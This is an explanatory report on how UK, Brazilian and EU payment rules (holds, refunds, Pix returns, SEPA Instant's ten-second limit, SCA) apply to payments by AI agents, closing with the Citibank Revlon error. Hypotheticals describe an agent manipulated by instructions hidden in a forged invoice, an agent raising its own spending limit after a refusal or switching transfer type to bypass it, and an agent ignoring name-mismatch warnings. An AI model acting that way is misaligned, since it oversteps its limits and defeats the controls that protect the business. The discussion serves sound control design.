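### Holding a suspect payment for up to 72 more hours

Faster Payments moves money faster than British law requires. A bank ordinarily has until the end of the next business day to get the money to the recipient's bank. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* has let the sender's bank hold a suspect payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The official explanatory memorandum, reproduced by Better Regulation, describes this as "up to a further 72 hours". Weekends don't count, so an order received on a Thursday could wait until the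 following Wednesday.

To delay a payment, the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires the suspicion to rest on objective facts rather than speculation, but the bank doesn't have to be certain. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but doesn't automatically justify a delay. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send it.

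The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and any information or action it needs from the customer. It must do so as soon as possible and no later than the end of the next business day, unless that would be unlawful. During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns any interest due, but the customer can't spend it. If the hold makes the customer late with a credit card payment, the bank must cover the resulting interest and charges. It doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment.

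The hold involves a person only after something has raised suspicion. The Financial Conduct Authority expects that banks will probably need branch staff, a phone line or some other human contact to deal with customers' questions. The hold works as a human check only if the bank also reaches a person at the customer's end. If the furniture maker's agent manages the inbox that receives the bank's notice, the agent might confirm the payment it got wrong. The company could avoid this by asking its bank to call a named manager.

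A hold can also cause mistakes. Some firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that a merchant might assume a delayed payment had been cancelled, then receive the money days later. They wanted banks to notify the payment initiation service as well as the customer, but the regulator did not require this. An agent that used such a service and received no confirmation might pay the invoice again by another route.

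Banks may hold payments made by agents more often than payments made by people. Freshfields notes that many fraud detection systems raise an alert when an account makes many payments in quick succession, which an agent can do for legitimate reasons. Banks will have to learn what is normal for a particular agent before they can tell when its behaviour is suspicious.

Pay.UK says banks may hold "a small percentage" of immediate payments for fraud or money laundering checks. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the number and value of the payments they hold, the reason for each hold, how long it lasts and whether the payment eventually goes through. Its 2024 guidance does not require banks to publish these records. The regulator planned to collect data through its ordinary supervision first and consult on permanent reporting later. The most useful figure would be the share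 of held payments that turned out to be genuine, because those customers were delayed unnecessarily.

Larger companies can agree with their bank that the hold provisions will not apply to them, so a company that relies on its bank to catch an agent's suspicious payments would need to check its contract first.

### Refunds for people tricked into paying

A hold helps only if the bank becomes suspicious in time. If it doesn't, British customers may be able to get a refund. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, so the bank receives a valid order from the real account holder. Banks used to refund victims under a voluntary code or their own policies. On 7 October 2024, a mandatory scheme replaced this arrangement, and the sending and receiving banks now each pay half of the refund (Payment Systems Regulator, *Publication of 2024 APP scams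 data*, 2025).

The Faster Payments refund scheme covers individuals, small businesses and charities with an annual income of less than £1 million. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, and banks can deduct an excess of up to £100. They normally have five business days to pay, or up to 35 if they need more information. They can reject a claim if the customer did not take enough care.

Between the start of the scheme and 31 March 2026, banks refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and 98 percent within 35, and rejected 3 percent because the customer had been careless. In the first quarter of 2026, refunds reached £72.6 million, the highest quarterly total so far, and the refund rate was 89 percent.

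These rates leave out many people who asked for their money back. Customers made about 438,300 claims over the 18 months, but only 301,500 qualified. Nearly a third fell outside the scheme, for example because the customer had a civil dispute with a seller. Claims about an AI agent's mistake, with no fraud involved, would probably fall outside it too.

The 88 percent measures how much money victims get back, not how much is recovered from fraudsters. Banks pay the refunds even if they recover nothing, which gives them a reason to stop scams before the payment leaves. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that banks had strengthened their controls since 2023 and that the refund requirement was a significant reason, though not the only one. *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), from the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow,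 put the fall in payment fraud after the scheme began at £73 million. It also described uneven results for victims, because some losses fall outside the scheme or exceed its limits. The Payment Systems Regulator planned a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the scheme.

### How Pix freezes money and returns it

In Brazil, the main tools operate at the recipient's bank, which can impose a precautionary block when it suspects fraud, using its own criteria. According to Banco Central do Brasil's guide to returning Pix payments (*Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, version 4.4), the recipient's bank credits the money to the recipient's account and immediately blocks it for up to 72 hours. If the bank concludes that the payment was fraudulent, it sends the money back. Otherwise it releases the money to the recipient.

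The recipient's bank has very little time to examine a payment before accepting it. The guide therefore recommends that banks regularly check their customers' fraud records and automatically block payments to customers with many fraud markers. A seller whose money is blocked by mistake can return the whole payment and ask the buyer to pay some other way. In Britain, money on hold is still in the sender's account, but in Brazil the payment has already settled and the sender depends on a bank it has no contract with.

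If the recipient's bank doesn't notice the fraud, the payer can use the special return mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials as MED. It has operated since 2021, and customers have been able to make claims in their banking app since October 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). Version 4.4 of the guide sets out these steps:

1. The payer reports the fraud to their bank, which must open a claim immediately, before judging whether the complaint is true. In 95 percent of cases it must do this within 30 minutes. The payment can be at most 80 days old.
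2. The central bank's account directory traces the money and notifies the banks that received it.
3. Each of those banks immediately blocks the requested amount, or whatever is left in the account. If more money arrives during the investigation, the bank blocks that too, up to the amount requested.
4. Each bank has seven days to decide whether its customer took part in the fraud.
5. The payer's bank then has 72 hours to ask for the money.
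6. The directory sends the requests to the receiving banks one at a time, and each normally has six hours to pay.

The whole process takes up to about 11 days, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported in February. Banks that follow the rules don't have to cover a shortfall with their own money, so a Brazilian victim bears the loss if the accounts are empty, whereas a British victim with a qualifying claim would still get a refund.

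The tracing in step 2 is the main change in the later version, which the central bank calls MED 2.0. The original mechanism could block and return money only from the first account that received it, and fraudsters quickly moved the money elsewhere. A presentation to banks, Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), gives the example of a victim who loses $1,000. The first account is empty, so the original mechanism would recover nothing. The later version finds $200 in a second account, nothing in a third, $50 in a fourth and the remaining $750 in a fifth.

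The directory can reach only accounts connected to the original payment by an unbroken chain of transfers that the banks accept as fraudulent. If a bank in the middle of the chain decides that its customer is innocent, the directory can't reach the accounts beyond that customer's unless another such chain leads to them. The victim may therefore not recover money that is still in a fraudster's account.

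Banks could use MED 2.0 from 26 November 2025 and had to use it from 2 February 2026, but at first it still covered only the original payment. The timetable in Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) set 11 May 2026 as the start date for tracing beyond that payment.

Before these changes, the mechanism recovered little. In October 2025, the central bank said that recoveries that year had averaged 9.3 percent of the money payers contested. Deeper tracing may have raised that share since. The figure may also understate recovery in genuine fraud cases, because it includes money from claims that the recipient's bank rejected. Even so, the share would have to rise more than fivefold for most of the contested money to be recovered.

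### A misread invoice and a manipulated agent

Suppose the furniture maker's agent reads a £2,000 invoice from an honest supplier as £20,000. In a second case, a thief emails a forged invoice, and the agent pays it without any person having seen it. The British and Brazilian measures apply differently to the two cases:

| Measure | Agent misreads an honest invoice | Forged invoice deceives only the agent |
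|---|---|---|
| UK hold | No, unless the bank suspects fraud | Yes, if the bank has reasonable grounds |
| UK refund | No | Unclear |
| Pix precautionary block | No, unless the recipient's bank suspects fraud | Yes, if the recipient's bank suspects fraud |
| Pix return mechanism | No, unless the payer's bank caused the error | Probably, if the recipient's bank accepts the claim |

A misread invoice involves no dishonesty, so neither a hold nor a refund would be available if the bank knew the facts. The bank might still catch the mistake by accident. If the supplier had recently changed its account number, the bank might suspect fraud, hold the payment, call the manager and learn that the amount was wrong. But a tenfold payment to a familiar account would look unusual, not fraudulent.

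Pix's return mechanism excludes payments that the payer mistakenly sends to the wrong person, makes with the wrong account details or submits twice. The recipient can choose to return all or part of the money within 90 days, but nobody can use the mechanism to force them to.

The payer's bank can request a return if it made the mistake itself, by sending a different amount from the one the customer ordered, sending one order twice, or sending money without an order. The recipient's bank then has 48 hours to return whatever is available in the account. The outcome could therefore depend on who runs the agent. If the furniture maker's own agent orders a payment of 20,000 reais, the bank has done what its customer asked. If the company orders a payment of 2,000 and an agent working for the bank sends 20,000, the error looks like the bank's operational failure.

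Customers have stronger protection under Pix Automático, a service for recurring payments that a customer authorises once in advance. If the bank sends a payment that doesn't match the authorisation, it must refund the customer with its own money. It can then try to recover the money from the recipient.

The British hold fits the case of the forged invoice well because the bank needs to suspect only that someone else's fraud led to the order, whether the thief deceived a person or a program. The refund scheme is harder to apply when the thief deceived a program, because the Payment Systems Regulator defines an APP scam as one in which a consumer "is deceived into sending a payment".

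A bank could argue that nobody deceived the furniture maker's owner, because the owner never saw the invoice. The owner could reply that the agent was acting for the business, and that the thief lied to take the business's money. The owner could also point to one of the regulator's examples of a scam, in which the person receiving the money is not who they claim to be. The owner's argument seems closer to the purpose of the scheme, but the bank's is closer to the wording.

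Human approval might help the business get a refund even if it failed to stop the fraud. If the owner had read the agent's summary and approved the payment, the forged invoice would have deceived a person, although only through the agent. This is a reason to have a human approver even if people are no better than software at spotting forgeries. However, the bank might argue that an owner who read only the summary and didn't open the invoice had not taken enough care.

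Pix avoids much of this difficulty because its test is whether the recipient committed fraud. The payer can claim a refund even after authorising the payment with a password or fingerprint, and the guide's list of eligible frauds is not exhaustive. But the mechanism does not take money from innocent sellers, so if a thief manipulated an agent into buying a laptop from an honest shop and having it delivered to the thief, the shop would keep the payment.

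In a May 2026 review of British rules on agent payments, the law firm Freshfields found none that explicitly covers authentication by something other than a human. British banks must normally confirm a payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent could instead present a digital token showing that its owner had already passed this check, but Freshfields advised that firms might need to seek guidance from regulators. It also found no guidance on who should pay when an agent exceeds its owner's spending limit or a fraudulent payment passes through an agent. It suggested that regulators might split the cost equally between banks, as the APP refund scheme does.

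In its 2024 guidance, the Financial Conduct Authority tells banks to treat orders from payment initiation services like orders from customers, unless they have objective, documented reasons not to. Without such reasons, a bank could not hold an agent's payments just because they came through one of these services. According to Freshfields, Parliament's Treasury Committee has also recommended that the regulator publish guidance on senior managers' responsibility for harm caused by AI.

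British data protection law generally gives people the right to know when a significant decision about them is automated and to ask for a person to review it. For an instant payment, however, the review might not happen until after the money has gone.

### What the recovery figures mean for review after execution

Brazil's figure of 9.3 percent is a realistic recovery rate for the earlier loss formula, at least for fraud. With the same hypothetical numbers and a $20,000 payment, the expected loss per payment is $18.33 with review after execution and $8.00 with approval before execution. Better review would barely reduce the loss. Even if reviewers found every wrong payment, approval would do better if it caught more than 9.3 percent of them.

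The British figure changes the result for the customer. If every error were a qualifying scam and banks refunded 88 percent of the money, the customer's expected loss from relying on later review would be £4.16 on a £20,000 payment, again compared with £8.00 for approval. A customer who is sure of a refund has less reason to check each payment. But the refund only moves the loss to the banks, which then have more reason to check payments before sending them. They can do most of this with software and call the customer when a payment looks suspicious.

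Neither percentage applies to the misread invoice, because the British figure covers qualifying scams and the Brazilian one covers claims under a mechanism that excludes the payer's own mistakes. An honest supplier may well return an overpayment in full, as in the earlier example of the timber merchant. A company could estimate how often this happens from its own past mistakes. It might then review payments to suppliers it has paid for years afterward, and check payments to new recipients before sending them.

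Brazil has also added automatic controls that apply before a payment is executed. Since November 2024, individuals using a device they haven't registered with their bank can send at most 200 reais per payment and 1,000 reais per day. An agent that accessed a personal account from an unregistered server would probably face the same limits, which would cap losses even if none of the money was recovered.

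Acting quickly can also help recover money, which is why Brazilian banks must open a claim before investigating it. A program could review each payment seconds after execution and alert the customer while the money was still in the account that first received it. This would give the customer a better chance of recovering money lost to fraud than a manager's check the next morning would. It would help less with honest mistakes, because the recipient would still decide whether to return the money.

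## SEPA Instant and its ten-second limit

European Union law sets how fast an instant payment must arrive. Banks agreed in 2017 on a common scheme for instant payments in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), but joining was optional. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) made instant euro payments compulsory for any bank that offers ordinary euro transfers. At least a third of the EU's payment providers still did not offer them at the time. Euro-area banks have had to receive instant payments since 9 January 2025 and send them since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries with other currencies have until 2027.

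Under the regulation, the recipient must have the money within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the payment order. This leaves room for human approval of an AI agent's payments, because a manager can take any amount of time to check an invoice before the order reaches the bank. Once the order has arrived, however, the bank's own staff cannot take their time reviewing it.

Banks can't charge more for an instant payment than for a comparable ordinary transfer, and they may make every euro transfer instant by default. A company that wants its agent to use slower payments will therefore have to specify them, because the agent can't save money by choosing them.

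### A payment drafted at 14:00:00 and approved at 14:07:30

Suppose the furniture maker is in the euro area. Its agent drafts a €20,000 payment to the timber supplier at 14:00:00. A manager approves the draft at 14:07:30, and the company's software immediately submits the order. The ten seconds start when the bank receives the order at 14:07:30, so the supplier must have the money by 14:07:40, and the seven and a half minutes between draft and approval don't count toward the limit.

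During the ten seconds, the furniture maker's bank checks that the order meets the conditions for payment and that the account holds enough money. It reserves or debits the €20,000 and sends the payment at once. The supplier's bank credits the supplier and confirms the credit. If no confirmation arrives in time, the furniture maker's bank must immediately restore the account to its earlier state. It must also tell the furniture maker whether the supplier received the money.

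The same two events can have a different result if the order reaches the bank at another moment:

| What happens | Bank receives the order | Supplier must have the money by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts the payment in the company's software at 14:00:00; manager approves and submits it at 14:07:30 | 14:07:30 | 14:07:40 |
| Agent enters the payment in online banking at 14:00:00; manager gives a required second approval at 14:07:30 | 14:07:30 | 14:07:40 |
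| Agent submits a complete order at 14:00:00; a bank employee approves it at 14:07:30 | 14:00:00 | 14:00:10 |
| Agent submits an order at 14:00:00 for execution at 15:00:00 | 15:00:00 | 15:00:10 |

The regulation doesn't mention second approvals, so the time in the second row depends on what counts as a payment order. If the furniture maker and its bank have agreed that every payment needs two approvals, an entry with only one is not yet a payment order, even though it is already on the bank's computer. The company should put this in its contract with the bank, which might otherwise treat the agent's entry as a complete order.

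In the third row, the employee's approval comes seven minutes and 20 seconds too late. An American bank could allow time for this approval because FedNow's time limit starts only when the bank sends its own message.

The last row uses a provision that lets the payer and the bank agree on a specific time for the payment. This gives the company an hour to check the payment, but the payment goes ahead if nobody looks at it, whereas a draft that needs approval would remain unsent. Cancelling within that hour may also be difficult, because the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), like the British rules, ends the right to revoke a scheduled order at the close of the previous business day.

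Submitting many orders as a package doesn't add time for a review either. The bank must start splitting the package immediately, and the ten seconds for each payment start when the bank separates it from the others.

### Where bank staff can still step in

A bank might offer customers its own agent that drafts payments and have staff check each draft before asking the customer to authorise it. No payment order exists at that point, so the ten seconds haven't started and staff can take as long as the customer will tolerate.

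This works only if the customer's later authorisation creates the order. Suppose the manager types "pay the timber invoice" to the bank's agent at 14:00:00, and the bank's terms treat that message as consent. The bank could then have received an order at that moment, before its employee had seen anything. Under PSD2 the bank and the customer agree on how the customer gives consent, so the bank can avoid the problem by requiring a separate confirmation of the finished draft.

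Once a bank has received an order, it can refuse it but has no general power to hold it for human review. PSD2 bars the bank from refusing an authorised order that meets all the conditions in its contract with the customer, unless the law requires a refusal. But the contract can require, for example, a manager's approval for large orders from the agent's login. If the agent submits a €20,000 order without that approval, the bank's software can refuse it within a second, without any employee of the bank reading it. The manager can then check the invoice and submit a new order, which has its own ten-second limit.

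### Checking the recipient's name

The regulation also requires a name check, similar to Britain's Confirmation of Payee, before the payer authorises a transfer, instant or not. If the supplier's bank finds that the name and account number don't match, the furniture maker's bank must warn that the money might go to somebody else. If the name almost matches, perhaps because of a spelling difference, that bank shows the name on the account.

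The bank runs this check as soon as it has the recipient's details and before it lets the payer authorise the payment. The check therefore falls outside the ten seconds, so a person can spend hours investigating a mismatch. The payer can also ignore the warning, because banks must not let the check prevent authorisation.

When an agent starts a transfer, the warning may reach only software. An agent instructed to clear the day's invoices might treat a mismatch as minor and send the payment anyway. If the bank performed the check properly, it isn't liable for sending the money to the wrong account, so the company bears the loss. The company could prevent this with a fixed rule that sends every mismatch to a manager, who would then review only the payments the bank had flagged.

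Companies that submit payments in packages can opt out of the name check, but that would be unwise for a company whose agent takes account numbers from emails. If a payment initiation service, rather than the payer, supplies the recipient's details, the service must ensure they are correct. If a bank or payment initiation service fails in these duties and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the payer's bank must refund it without delay.

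### Spending limits and sanctions screening

A payer can ask its bank to set a limit on instant payments, either per payment or per day. The bank must refuse an order that exceeds the limit and tell the payer how to change the limit. With a €25,000 daily limit, the furniture maker's agent could pay the €20,000 invoice once, but the bank would refuse a duplicate payment on the same day.

The payer can change the limit at any time before placing an order. If the agent's login can change it, the agent may read the refusal, raise the limit and try again. The company needs to reserve permission to change the limit for a person or a separate system. The agent could also get around the limit by using another kind of transfer, as with FedNow's thresholds.

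The time limit conflicted with human review in sanctions screening even before agents became common. Banks used to compare the names in each payment with lists of people and organisations whose assets the EU had frozen. These checks flagged a very large number of payments, most of them innocent. Staff couldn't investigate them within seconds, so banks rejected them.

The regulation replaced this check on each payment with a check on the bank's own customers. Banks must compare these customers with the lists at least once a day and immediately after any change to the lists. They may not repeat the comparison during an instant payment, but they can still check for money laundering and for other kinds of sanctions.

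The check therefore still comes before execution, and staff have time to investigate a match. The method works because whether a customer is on the list doesn't depend on the payment they are about to make. An agent's mistakes do depend on the payment, so a daily check of the timber supplier's account could not show whether the furniture maker owes the supplier €20,000.

### Whether an agent can authenticate a payment

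When a payer starts an electronic payment, PSD2 normally requires strong customer authentication (SCA), the same two-part identity check that British law requires. The two elements must be independent and can be something the payer knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Freshfields points out that the usual methods rely on a human to enter a PIN, provide a biometric or respond to a notification.

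Software has no fingerprint, but it can store a password and a cryptographic key, which could technically supply the two elements SCA requires. However, SCA is meant to verify the customer, and an agent that holds all of a manager's credentials shows only that somebody gave them to it. If the manager did, that may have broken the bank's terms.

European technical standards also require dynamic linking for online payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the resulting authentication code works only for that amount and recipient. If the manager approves €20,000 for the timber supplier and the agent then changes the amount or the account, the code becomes invalid.

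Dynamic linking protects a payment from changes after approval, but not from mistakes already in the draft. It also makes it harder for an agent to rely on a token from its owner's earlier authentication. A token for one invoice could include the exact amount and recipient, but a token for "any supplier, up to €5,000" includes neither, so it probably wouldn't satisfy dynamic linking unless the payment qualified for an exemption.

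Several exemptions could help an agent, although banks don't have to offer them. A payer can use SCA to create a list of trusted recipients, and the bank may then skip SCA for payments to them. The bank may also skip it for later payments in a series with the same amount and recipient. For companies, the bank may skip SCA when they use payment processes available only to businesses, if the national regulator is satisfied that these are as secure as SCA. This may suit the furniture maker best, because its accounting system's connection to the bank could authenticate payments without a person approving each one.

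The standards also allow one authentication for a batch of payments, using a code that covers the total amount and the listed recipients. A manager could approve 80 invoices at once, and the agent couldn't add another recipient afterwards. But the agent could shift €5,000 from one listed supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the list, so a company would need a separate control to catch that.

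In a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), a shop starts a payment under a mandate that the customer gave it earlier, and the customer doesn't have to authenticate again. According to *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), the text that EU governments adopted in October for a new Payment Services Regulation wouldn't let an agent use this route for a purchase that its owner had requested. A standing mandate to the merchant itself would still work.

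European law therefore pushes many payments towards human approval before execution, but does not require it for all of them. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that payments made by AI agents have no special regime and remain subject to PSD2 and its standards for strong customer authentication (SCA).

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes many of the EU's detailed banking rules, has made only general statements about agents. The EBA (2025) found that 55 percent of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in dealings with consumers. The most common uses included detecting fraud and helping call-centre staff, but not starting payments. In November 2025, the EBA saw no immediate need to issue or revise guidelines in response to the EU's AI Act, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. The EBA didn't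 say in either case whether an agent can authenticate a payment. The European Commission could address the question in its report on remaining obstacles to instant payments, due by April 2027, but the 2024 regulation doesn't require it to.

A joint report by the European Central Bank and the EBA (2025) found that SCA remained effective against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that fraudsters increasingly manipulated payers. For example, a manager who believes a forged invoice will authenticate the payment correctly. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at around 0.002 percent of the value of all payments.

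### Asking for the money back

The rulebook of the European Payments Council, the banking body that runs the SEPA scheme, has two procedures for requesting the return of a payment. The payer's bank can start a recall if it sent a payment twice, a technical problem caused a mistaken payment, or the payment was fraudulent. The payer can also ask its bank to request the money back for another reason, such as a wrong account number or amount, or without giving a reason.

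| Reason for the request | Deadline for sending it |
|---|---|
| Duplicate payment or technical problem | 10 banking business days after execution |
| Fraud | 13 months after execution |
| Wrong account number, wrong amount or no stated reason | 13 months after execution |

The recipient's bank has 15 banking business days to answer, so the furniture maker may wait three weeks to learn whether it will get back any of the money its supplier received within ten seconds.

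If the agent misread €2,000 as €20,000, the furniture maker would use the procedure for a wrong amount, and the supplier would have to agree to the return. A second order for an invoice already paid might count as a duplicate, but the furniture maker's bank could argue that it had correctly executed two separate orders. The furniture maker could still request a return in its own name after the ten-day deadline for duplicates had passed.

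The recipient's bank can refuse to return the money if the account is closed or doesn't hold enough, or if the recipient refuses consent or doesn't reply. These procedures give a company more time to discover a mistake, but they are less useful for recovering money from a recipient determined to keep it.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2, but it isn't law yet. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, reached an agreement in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

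The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament still had to hold its second reading, and the committee's chair had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without changes. The PSR would enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months later, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Even if it were published in January 2027, most of it wouldn't apply until late 2028, and the provisions on checking recipients' names would follow six months later.

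The April 2026 compromise text, published in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require a bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. A mismatch between name and account number wouldn't be enough on its own. For an ordinary transfer, the bank would tell the payer what information it needed and make all reasonable efforts to contact them before deciding.

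For an instant payment, the bank wouldn't have to notify the payer. It would use its own monitoring and any other information it had to decide whether to execute the order. The clause on suspension overrides the deadline for ordinary transfers but doesn't mention the ten-second limit. In practice, software would probably have to either execute or refuse the payment, whereas a British bank can hold a suspect payment for up to 72 more hours and ask the customer about it.

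If a bank had good reason to suspect fraud and didn't suspend the payment, the payer would bear none of the loss unless the payer had acted fraudulently. The bank would have to prove that it had complied. Banks would then have a strong incentive to refuse doubtful payments, perhaps including legitimate bursts of payments from agents. But the text keeps the rule that a bank can't refuse an authorised order that meets the conditions in its contract with the customer, so it couldn't refuse a payment merely because an agent had prepared it.

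The text would also make spending limits harder for an agent to bypass. When a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase would take effect only after four hours, and the bank would have to notify the customer of the request immediately. A manager who saw the notice could step in before the agent used the higher limit. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out of it, but only after the existing delay had passed.

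### Liability for an agent's payment under the new rules

Under the April text, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove the payment was authorised, and a record of successful strong customer authentication isn't necessarily enough. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the payer.

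These rules probably wouldn't help the furniture maker if its agent misread an invoice. The company gave the agent access and agreed with the bank on a procedure for giving consent, and the agent followed it. The company could argue that it never consented to pay ten times what it owed, but the bank could reply that it can't know what a customer privately meant.

A manipulated agent is a harder case. The text treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the customer's consent. Suppose a thief hides instructions in an invoice that make the agent change the recipient's account number. The furniture maker could argue that the thief changed the payment using the agent, and the bank could answer that the order came from the company's own software through the agreed channel. If a manager had already approved the payment, dynamic linking should have invalidated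 the approval when the account number changed, so the dispute is more likely where nobody approved the individual payment.

Lawyers disagree about how new this problem is. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a set of notes from a June meeting, records the view that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. Several participants thought existing law could adapt, as it had for automated trading. Participants also discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. A court could treat the extra £2 as a breach of the agent's instructions, but the bank would see only a valid order for £202.

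The PSR's new refund for deceived customers is narrower than Britain's. It covers consumers manipulated by a fraudster who pretended to be their bank and used channels attributed to that bank. The consumer must report the fraud to the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. A forged timber invoice falls outside this refund because the thief is pretending to be a supplier and the furniture maker isn't a consumer. The furniture maker's best claim would be that the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and let the payment through anyway.

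## Citibank's Revlon payment: three people approved an error

The American, British and European rules all allow a person to approve a payment before the bank executes it. This protects the sender only from the errors that person catches. On 11 August 2020, three people approved a Citibank transaction that mistakenly sent about $894 million of the bank's own money. Some recipients refused to return the money and Citibank sued, so court opinions describe the approval almost minute by minute.

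### What Citibank meant to send

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), a federal appeals court decision, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The principal, the borrowed money Revlon still owed, wasn't due until September 2023.

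A few lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one, so Citibank had to rebuild the old loan in its software without those lenders. The easiest way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal would go to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

By default, the software sent money out of the bank. To keep the principal there, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields. Citibank's manual listed all three, but everyone who handled the transaction believed one was enough.

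Citibank used a stricter version of maker-checker control for this transaction, with a maker, a checker and a final approver. The maker filled in one field and asked for approval at 5:45 p.m. The checker reviewed the entry, concluded that the principal would stay in the bank, and emailed that conclusion to the approver, a senior manager in Delaware. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

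When the checker was releasing the payment, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without an amount, and a prompt to continue. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked yes. About an hour later, the maker sent him screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. The maker saw nothing wrong, because he thought the larger amount had gone to the wash account.

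Extra approvers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three people misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. But if all three have learned the same wrong rule, the second and third won't catch the errors it causes. Similarly, a manager who reads only an AI agent's summary won't catch the agent's mistakes if the summary repeats them.

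### How much came back on request

The checker found the error at about 9 the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's expected and actual payments. He and the approver first blamed the software, and the approver warned colleagues that the wash account didn't work. Later that day, he learned that the team had left two fields empty. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., about 20 hours after sending it.

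Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so a program could have made a similar comparison before the money left, without involving a fourth person.

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, or 43 percent of the principal. Ten managers acting for another 126 lenders kept about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep the money. Investors doubted Revlon could repay its debt, and the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so a lender that returned $1 million would get back a claim on Revlon worth $200,000 to $300,000.

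Six of the ten managers didn't know about the extra money until Citibank asked for it back. An earlier request would also have reached the other four sooner, but all ten would have had the same financial reason to keep the money.

Citibank filed its first lawsuit six days after the payment, and the trial court froze the disputed money. When Citibank lost at trial, it asked for the freeze to continue during its appeal. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the bank feared that, even if it won the appeal, it might have trouble recovering the money once the managers distributed it to their clients.

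### Why the lenders won and then lost

New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake. Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor who receives the money as payment of a debt may keep it if they did not mislead the sender and had no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court adopted this exception in *Banque Worms* (1991). A company had told its bank to repay a loan and then changed its mind, but the bank sent the lender nearly $2 million anyway. The court let the lender keep the money because the loan was due and the lender had no reason to suspect a mistake.

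In February 2021, the trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied the same exception to the Revlon lenders. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman found that the lenders had reasonably believed the payment was intentional, because a bank as sophisticated as Citibank was very unlikely to send almost $1 billion by accident.

The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in September 2022 on two grounds. The first was that the lenders did have notice of the mistake. In the appeals court's view, it didn't matter whether they had honestly and reasonably believed the payment was genuine. The test was whether a prudent investor who stood to lose money if the payment was a mistake would have asked about it. The court listed four warning signs:

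- Citibank had not told the lenders in advance that Revlon would repay early, as the loan agreement required.
- Revlon appeared to be insolvent and unable to raise almost $1 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt at a fraction of its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made investors an offer designed to avoid having to repay the loan early.

A phone call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake, and none of the ten managers made one.

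The second ground was that the exception covers only money the creditor is already entitled to receive. The debt in *Banque Worms* was due, but Revlon's was not due for another three years.

In December 2022, Citibank reached an agreement with the remaining holdout lenders. It had recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments by then, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). The judge dismissed the case after the last lenders agreed to return their share of the outstanding $504 million, BNN Bloomberg reported.

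Citibank therefore recovered 43 percent of this payment by asking for it back, and close to 100 percent after more than two years of litigation if the lenders kept to the agreement. With the hypothetical catch rates used earlier, approval does better than later review when 43 percent is recovered and worse when nearly all of it is, before counting legal fees and the lost use of the money. A furniture maker would not spend two years in court over $20,000, and a court's freeze would probably come too late against a thief.

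The Revlon payments were wires, not instant payments, but the same legal argument could arise for instant payments. The court in *Banque Worms* relied partly on the importance Article 4A gives to finality, and Article 4A also covers FedNow payments. Citibank split the principal among 315 lenders, an average of $2.8 million each, so many of the payments would fit under FedNow's present limit of $10 million.

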